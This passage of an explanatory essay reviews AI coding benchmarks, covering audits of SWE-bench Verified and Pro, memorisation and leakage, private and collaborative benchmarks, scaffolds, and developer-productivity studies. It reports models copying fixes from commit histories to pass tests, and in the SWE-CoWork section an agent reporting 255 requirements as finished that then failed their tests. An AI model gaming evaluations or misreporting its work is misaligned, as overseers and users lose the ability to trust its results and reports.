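For such tasks, a model needs a scaffold that lets it search files, edit them and run commands. SWE-agent, an early scaffold, solved about 12.5% of SWE-bench, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). Some of the failures were due to flaws in the benchmark, because issues could be vague and tests could reject correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The best systems solved more than 50% of these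 by the end of that year and more than 70% by late 2025. Kadam reports that the top score had reached 97.00% by 1 September 2026.

### Flawed tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark by then. In February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

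In 49 tasks, the tests require details that are missing from the issue. For example, the programmer who fixed the type-hint problem added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In 26 other tasks, the tests check for behaviour beyond what is described in the issue. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmer fixed three, and the tests cover all three.

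The engineers reviewed only tasks that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that the engineers did not review.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had memorized the tasks. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when told little more than the task's number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so a second model checked for this.

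Memory helps most where the tests are unfair. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't clearly specified in the issue. GPT-5.2 included the parameter, and its reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible.

The company concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the test. It supports this with striking examples but gives no figure for how many tasks each model remembered. The later top score of 97.00% strengthens the case. A system with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that the engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. It may have guessed some names from a project's conventions, but remembering the fixes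 would be an easier way to pass so many.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In the same post, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, where it had found less evidence of memorisation. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the audit worked. An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated these tasks and could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming a view from the description, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis.

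The auditors considered a task broken for any of four reasons:

- The tests demand details of the implementation that the description does not specify.
- The description leaves out a requirement that the tests check and that a reader could not reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

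The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could also be lower, because the engineers knew that every task they reviewed was suspected of being broken, which may have made them quicker to find fault. Mixing in some tasks that the filter had passed would have helped test for this.

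Some flaws make a task easier, so scores are not necessarily a third too low just because a third of the tasks are broken. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. In the other 180 or so broken tasks, the flaws mostly make correct solutions fail. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of these 180.

*OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A commit history records every change to a project, and in these cases it included the fix, so a model could copy the fix without having seen the task in training.

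A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* separately audited the full set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some are unsolvable because their tests require the exact class names the original programmer used. The contributor reported the problem on the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

Both of OpenAI's audits found that the tests were poorly suited to judging other solutions. Programmers write tests to check their own fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to allow for every other correct solution. Each HumanEval description was written together with its tests, which made unfair requirements less common but did not eliminate them.

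### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Keeping the tasks private prevents most leakage. Google has reported results for its Gemini models on Natural2Code, a private set of Python problems similar to HumanEval's. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) applies the idea to larger projects, using private code licensed from businesses. Its tasks involve work such as calculating taxes, correcting bills and moving customers to a new system. The best result was 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code.

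Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Eight combinations of model and scaffold made 640 attempts in total, eight per task for each combination. If a model always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the standard error of its score would still be about 15 points, no matter how many attempts it made.

Outsiders also cannot check the grading. If three of the ten tasks were as flawed as those in SWE-bench Pro, only Specific Labs could find out. The tasks are not completely private either, because a tester has to send them to a company's servers to test its model, one of the leakage routes that Matton and colleagues describe.

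SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, 858 that its makers hold back, and 276 from private code, according to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*. If a model scores much higher on the public tasks than on the others, the public ones could have leaked into its training data, though the others might also be harder. OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks.

### SWE-CoWork and the unfinished assignment

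Even a well-made SWE-bench task starts with a written issue, whereas programmers often have to find out what their colleagues want. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests whether an agent can do this, using 101 assignments, each in a different real repository. The agent works in a simulated company where a language model plays its 26 colleagues. It starts with a short note and has to gather the requirements from colleagues and company records, resolve contradictions, write the code and hand it over.

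The assignments are large. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, and the agent has eight hours, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German report on the benchmark. These are the results for the three best of the eleven models:

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
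| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The two columns are compatible because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. Suppose an assignment has m separate requirements, and the agent meets each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing it is

$$p^m$$

If a model meets each requirement independently with probability p = 0.63, it has a 6% chance of meeting all of them on a task with only six. HumanEval also requires a solution to pass every test, but this matters less there because the tests of a single short function tend to pass or fail together.

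Independent failures do not explain everything, however. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements in advance, it passed about 79% of the tests. If each assignment had six requirements that failed independently, the share of completed assignments should have risen to 24%, but it did not change. The written requirements apparently helped with parts of many assignments, but nearly all of them still had at least one unsolved problem.

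Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Colleagues asked it to wait 450 times, and in 153 of those cases it never asked again. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, more than half involved a requirement that Claude already knew. Of the 826 requirements that it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

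The simulated colleagues are a weakness of the study, since real ones might be more or less helpful, but they cannot explain the result when the requirements were complete. The all-or-nothing score is also harsh, because a programmer could often finish an assignment that lacks one feature. Still, falsely reporting that the work is finished is harmful in itself, since someone else then has to find the error.

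Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found the same weakness in a test without colleagues. Ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% when the requests came in chains of 20, each building on the last. The agents stopped when their own tests passed, and later requests built on errors that those tests had missed. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time. Telling them once that a request had failed, and giving them one attempt to repair it, raised completion in the chains from 51% to 59%. Reliable feedback helped, as it did with HumanEval scaffolds, but most of the shortfall remained.

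### What developers report in late 2026

According to Kadam, the coding benchmarks that dominate model releases in 2026 use whole repositories or agents. Kadam lists DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode, SlopCodeBench, GSO, SWE-fficiency and SusVibes, but not HumanEval, which Kadam describes as having saturated before SWE-bench Verified did. Researchers still use HumanEval+, as Kadam did, because it takes little compute to run and allows comparison with older work.

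DeepSWE is the closest to SWE-bench. It has 113 expert-checked problems in five programming languages and uses private code to limit leakage, as *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes. Some of the other tests grade more than whether the code works. SlopCodeBench measures how far code deteriorates as agents repeatedly extend their own programs. On SusVibes, leading agents write code that works but is insecure in about four tasks out of ten.

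Model developers also describe work that no benchmark covers. The first example in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is software migrations that the company's engineers could not have completed without the models. Such examples are realistic, but outsiders cannot repeat them, and companies naturally choose successes to report.

No test so far combines new problems, realistic work, reliable grading and public tasks:

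| Test | New to the model? | Type of work | Main weakness in grading | Can outsiders inspect the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | No | One short function | Few tests per item | Yes |
| LiveCodeBench | Yes, after the cutoff | Contest problems | Few recent problems | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | Fixing an issue | At least 82 of 500 tasks flawed | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | Partly | Longer changes | About 30% of public tasks broken | Public part only |
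| Real-SWE | Very likely | Changes to business software | Only ten tasks | No |
| SWE-CoWork | At its release | Large assignments with colleagues | Simulated colleagues | Yes |

The second and last columns conflict, because publishing the tasks lets others find mistakes but also allows the tasks to end up in training data. LiveCodeBench avoids this conflict by replacing its problems with new ones that contest organisers write anyway, but nobody produces well-specified repository tasks at the same rate.

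Stricter grading can also lower a score substantially. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* grades each model on its 100 tasks by two standards. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 61.8% by the basic standard but 39.3% by the stricter one, called the "tasteful" solve rate. The benchmark's stated aims include code that fits the project's existing conventions. The top three models rank in the same order under both standards.

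### Scores that belong to a model and its scaffold

An agent needs a scaffold to work on a repository, so every score on these tests depends on both the model and the scaffold. Models can therefore get unequal help from their scaffolds, as they can from HumanEval prompts, but testers can't fix this by going back to a plain prompt.

One solution is to give all models the same scaffold. The leading models in Snorkel AI's ranking all use a simple one called Mini-SWE-Agent. They get the same amount of help, but a scaffold can suit one model better than another, as the plain prompt suited o3-mini. Other settings can also differ. Claude Fable 5.1 is third in that ranking at medium effort, while the two models above it used high effort.

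The alternative is to let each model use the scaffold its developer built for it, which is closer to what customers get. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models find bugs in interactive software, does this where such a scaffold exists and otherwise uses Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with OpenAI's 2021 model. Grok 4.6 came first with 59.0%, using a scaffold from the company Cursor, and Qwen 3.8 Flash scored 57.5% in Codex. It is unknown whether Qwen would still trail in Cursor's scaffold. The two differed far more in time and cost than in score. Grok averaged 12 minutes and $6.41 per task, and Qwen averaged 102 minutes and $0.76.

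Changes to a scaffold make it harder to follow progress over time. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page of independent results, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so higher scores after that date may partly reflect the upgrade. Epoch AI also runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could get to work on its own computers, so its scores cover a slightly different set of tasks from those of developers who run all 500.

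A tester can at least check a new setup against a known result. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, did this for SWE-bench Pro by reproducing the score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 with the same scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also lists the hardware CAIS used, because computing resources may affect results, and mentions faults that CAIS found and fixed in the testing software. Matching the score for one model is reassuring, but the setup may still suit another model poorly.

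Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, divided 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into steps and gave the agent one step at a time, as a user might. This did not consistently change the share of tasks solved, but it roughly doubled the cost of running the agent.

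## Does a higher score mean better programming?

A HumanEval problem leaves a programmer little to decide. The model never has to read someone else's code, split a program into parts, find a bug or ask what an unclear request means. Nobody has to maintain the code, and the tests do not check whether an attacker could exploit it.

Requests to coding agents are much more varied than HumanEval's problems. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an article written by AI, reports that JetBrains Research analysed 4,782 real agent sessions. New features made up 18.9% of the work and bug fixes 25.9%, though these shares may cover only the longer sessions. The rest was questions, planning, review and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Writing a new function from a complete description would account for only part of the 18.9%.

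HumanEval also covers a narrow range of difficulty. Sharifloo and colleagues found that models fail more often on LiveCodeBench tasks with more complex code, but found no significant relationship on HumanEval. This is probably because HumanEval's solutions are all short, so their complexity varies little. Failures on HumanEval must then depend mostly on other things, such as special cases and unclear descriptions.

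A narrow test can still be a good guide to broader ability. A vocabulary quiz covers little of what readers do, yet people who do well on it tend to read well. HumanEval could work the same way if models with higher scores also did better at other programming tasks.

### How closely the score tracks other tests

Across a wide range of models, those with higher scores on HumanEval or its extension HumanEval+ also tend to do better on other programming problems. HumanEval scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with scores on new problems written by Matton and colleagues, and HumanEval+ scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on the easy contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line prediction from one score accounts for about 85% of the variation in the other in the first case and 52% in the second.

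Other researchers have looked for a common factor, a single quantity that would explain why some models do well on many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 156 models on ten widely used tests. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every test correlated with it at more than 0.76. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports one general factor, along with weaker links between tests that share content, such as mathematics. It cites earlier work that found three factors instead.

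*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) combines the scores of 19 models on HumanEval and four other tests, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, and advanced science. HumanEval has a weight of 0.45 in the main component. The squares of the five weights have to add up to 1, so five equally important tests would each have a weight of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.447. HumanEval is therefore about as typical of the group as the other tests.

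This is weaker support for HumanEval than it looks, because most of these tests don't involve programming. Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so HumanEval would fit the common factor even if it measured only general ability. The 0.92 correlation with another set of programming problems is more relevant, although those problems have the same form as HumanEval's and so leave out the same things.

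*SwiftEval* (2025), which introduces a test for the programming language Swift, however, offers some evidence against HumanEval as a measure of coding ability. Model size correlated at 0.50 with scores on the new test but only 0.30 with scores on HumanEval, and the researchers suspect that models had memorised HumanEval. But size is a poor standard for judging a test, since a small recent model can be better than a large old one.

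### Why the correlation fades near the top

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. The paper suggests that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal weights of HumanEval and MMLU in the main component. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, so the models with scores on both tests are probably recent and strong. Their HumanEval scores would then differ little, which could lower the correlation. The paper also accepts correlations based on as few as five models, and with five, the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 would run from about −0.87 to 0.89.

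Statisticians call the underlying problem restriction of range. Suppose that eight imaginary models take HumanEval and a harder programming test:

| Model | HumanEval | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% |
| B | 45% | 12% |
| C | 60% | 20% |
| D | 75% | 30% |
| E | 90% | 48% |
| F | 92% | 40% |
| G | 95% | 52% |
| H | 97% | 44% |

The correlation is 0.97 over all eight models but 0.08 over E, F, G and H alone. The irregularities in the harder test's scores are the same in both calculations, but they are small compared with the gap between A and H and large compared with the gap between E and H.

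A standard formula estimates how far a correlation should fall. If r is the correlation over all models, and u is the standard deviation of HumanEval scores among the top models divided by the standard deviation among all of them, the correlation among the top models is

$$r_{\text{top}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every score. Scores spread evenly between 90% and 97% have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the standard deviation across all models is 20 points, u is 0.1, and a correlation of 0.92 across all models falls to 0.23 among those scoring between 90% and 97%.

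Chance also accounts for more of the differences between top models. In the earlier example of two models that solved 156 and 152 items, the gap had a standard error of 1.7 points, which implies about 1.2 points of noise in each score. That much noise would make up roughly a third of the variance among scores between 90% and 97%, before counting any differences in prompts and harnesses.

A correlation of 0.23 would not mean that the top models lack the skill HumanEval tests, since nearly all of them have it.

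### Programmers with better and worse models

A correlation between two benchmarks still doesn't show that a higher-scoring model helps anyone program. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly by giving 243 people, about 80% of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some participants worked alone, and the others had one of seven models, either in a chat window or as an autocomplete tool that suggests the next lines. The 17 tasks included HumanEval problems, exercises in rearranging data, and changes to existing code. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in.

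People without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, a statistically significant difference. CodeLlama-34B saved 64 seconds and GPT-4o saved 60, but chance could explain either figure. People with CodeLlama-7B, the weakest model, took 10 seconds longer than those without a model. No model significantly changed the number of tasks completed, but participants finished only 3.6 on average, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

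Productivity did not rise in proportion to HumanEval scores. These are the results for the chat versions, with the gains in score given in relative terms:

| Change of model | Gain on HumanEval | Time saved per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B to CodeLlama-34B | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| CodeLlama-34B to GPT-3.5 | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

GPT-4o was not significantly faster to work with than GPT-3.5 either. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may stop bringing practical benefits. The evidence for such a point is weak, because each condition had only 25 to 35 people and the two intervals in the table overlap a lot. Time savings were unlikely to rise in proportion to scores anyway, since people also have to understand the task, describe it to the model and check the answer. If those steps take 60% of the time,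 even a perfect and instant model can save no more than 40%.

The results by type of task are less favorable to HumanEval. Participants with a model took 26.3% less time on data exercises and 17.1% less on editing code, but 11.4% more on the algorithm problems, which came from HumanEval. The researchers treat these differences as suggestive. A plausible explanation for the slowdown is that the benchmark gives the model a complete docstring, whereas participants had to write their own requests and may have left something out.

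The study does support using HumanEval to tell a very weak assistant from a useful one. But the study can't show much about professional work, since all its tasks were short enough for an experienced programmer to finish in 20 minutes.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied longer tasks in large, mature projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

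Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 92.1% of HumanEval in tests by Yu and colleagues. A high score was evidently not enough for a model to save time for people who already knew their code very well.

The trial compared work done with AI to work done without it, rather than a high-scoring model to a low-scoring one, so it does not show that HumanEval scores are unrelated to usefulness. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may apply only to experienced developers on demanding projects, and that later models could speed up the same developers.

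METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

Even these estimates are unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks he or she was assigned to do without it. The missing tasks were probably those where AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true benefit is larger than estimated.

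Asking people about the benefit avoids this problem but depends on their judgment, which was badly wrong in the first trial. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Some of the speedup is on work that would not have been worth doing before, such as a dashboard the project doesn't need.

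A newer design has everyone do the same task, so nobody can hold work back. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a pilot with a single task, but it compares two models. Both would very probably score in the 90s on HumanEval, so the benchmark could not have predicted a difference of this size.

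### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In real projects, maintainers, the people responsible for the project, usually read a proposed change and decide whether to accept it, rather than accepting any code that passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

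The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect changing standards or personal taste. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. An approval rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%.

After this adjustment, approval rates still averaged 24 points below the automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the reported fault, problems the tests should have caught.

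The models had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as human contributors usually do, which put them at a disadvantage. However, the maintainers helped them by not counting missing tests against the patches. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. METR also found that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but that result is weak and loses significance when the analysis includes only the models that were the best at their release.

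These findings don't provide a way to correct HumanEval scores. HumanEval solutions are standalone functions, which can't break unrelated code or ignore a project's conventions, so two of the main reasons for rejection don't apply.

### From a better model to more finished work

In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the same developers before, during and after the interruption. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and checked whether each one was accepted within seven days. Developers who had not been using Fable 5 were the comparison group.

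Most of the affected developers went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. According to Pipeline Mag, the study covered 297 of these developers and 8,908 others. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of accepted pull requests by an estimated 1.4 points, but the interval, from −1.4 to +4.3, includes zero. Five upgrades to other models during 2026 made no clear difference either.

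Accepted pull requests are a crude measure of finished work. About 95% were accepted by the same person who wrote the change, so acceptance shows little more than that the developer considered the job done. A small correction also counts as much as a major feature. If developers mostly gave the agent tasks that the older model could already handle, as Hua suggests, the count could not reveal the better model's advantage. METR's pilot gave its participants a task where every further improvement counted, which may be why the choice of model mattered so much more there.

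High scores also don't guarantee that a model can meet an employer's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of many benchmarks. The best models failed SWE-CoWork's large assignments more than nine times out of ten.

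### Code that works but is slow, untidy or insecure

Even when code does what the description asks, it can be hard to read, slow or open to attack. Kadam reviewed 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, of ways to improve qualities such as readability, speed and security. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one each aimed to improve, so most could not show, for example, whether a technique for making code more secure also made it harder to read.

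Kadam then used one model, Gemma 4 31B, to compare 66 techniques with a simple alternative called best-of-n, giving each technique and its alternative the same amount of computation. Best-of-n generates several programs and keeps the one that ranks highest. The ranking depends partly on a static analyser, a tool that looks for known faults without running the code.

Of the 66 techniques, 51 improved the quality they targeted compared with a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n, and 22 were clearly worse than it. Even if all 66 were only as good as best-of-n, we would expect one or two to beat it by chance at 95% intervals. As with the HumanEval scaffolds, much of the apparent benefit came from having more attempts.

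The review also contains an example of Goodhart's law. One technique sends the issues the analyser reports back to the model and asks it to fix them. This reduced the number of reported issues more than best-of-n did, but a language model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested.

Kadam also found that, among thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, though not more efficient code. A correctness benchmark that separates weak models from strong ones therefore gives some indirect information about maintainability and security, even though it measures neither.

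The absolute level of security can still be low. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested four models on 200 tasks, each built around a particular security flaw. Checkmarx, which sells software-security products, funded the work and says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw.

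These figures show how much a test of correctness can miss. An earlier generation of models had solved 44% to 61% of the tasks, so a chart of working answers would show great progress but not the flaws. The figures don't mean that two-thirds of all AI-written code is insecure, because every task contained a trap and ordinary programming has fewer.

In one of the two benchmarks Kabanov used, the model whose code was most often correct ranked last for security. This seems to contradict Kadam, but Kabanov compared four leading models with similar abilities. A correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range, as it is among scores between 90% and 97%.

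Some of the weakness came from how the models were prompted, since they could often have written the right defence but didn't. Telling them to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 points on the tasks set in real projects. Requiring them to list possible attacks before writing the code raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. According to Lagonsin, the extra checks took four to five times as much computation.

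### Competition, minimum check or real progress

One view is that HumanEval scores now mostly reflect competition to score well on the test, and there is good evidence of this for some models. Many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ but poorly on new contest problems, and phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder came from problems that closely resembled its training exercises. Among the leading models, a gap of two or three points could easily come from the prompt, the test harness, leaked problems or luck.

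The leading companies' models, though, scored about the same on easy contest problems from after their training cutoffs as on HumanEval+. If competition explained most of the score for every model, their scores should also have fallen sharply on the new problems. HumanEval is also missing from Kadam's list of the tests that dominate model releases in 2026, so developers now have less reason to tune their models to it.

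Others defend HumanEval as a minimum check. Writing a short function from a clear description is a basic part of programming, and a model that often fails at it will struggle with larger jobs. The test also takes little compute to run, and small models' scores still vary enough to tell the models apart.

A low HumanEval score may come from a bad match between prompt and harness, as o3-mini's 59.8% probably did, so a tester should read some of the failed answers before concluding that the model is weak. A high score from a small model is weaker evidence of programming ability than it seems, because training on similar exercises can raise the score a lot, as it probably did for DeepSeek's smallest model. HumanEval is still useful for such models alongside a newer test, but it is risky to rely on alone.

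The remaining view is that the number is inflated but that real gains in skill drove most of the rise. A rough calculation supports this. Codex scored 28.8% in 2021 and GPT-5.1 scored 95.1% in 2025, a rise of 66 points. Under the stricter tests of HumanEval+, GPT-5.1's score drops to 87.2%. Suppose also that a quarter of the items leaked, the share OpenAI found for GPT-4, and that GPT-5.1 would have failed them in the same proportion as the others without the leak. Its score would then be

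$$\frac{0.872-0.25}{1-0.25} = 0.829$$

or about 83%. Codex deserves an allowance for its prompt, too. The best fixed prompt that Döderlein and colleagues found added about 14 points to the score of a later version of Codex at a low temperature, which would bring the 2021 model to about 43%. That leaves a gap of 40 points, or three-fifths of the original rise.

Most of these allowances favour the sceptics. Codex's score still benefits from the weaker tests, and the points added to it come from the best of many prompts. Evidence outside HumanEval also points to real gains. In METR's merge study, maintainers who did not know which model had written a patch accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

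The calculation doesn't account for training on exercises that resemble HumanEval without copying it. Training on such exercises added more than 20 points to phi-1's score, and some of that gain was real improvement. Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models knows how many such exercises those models trained on.
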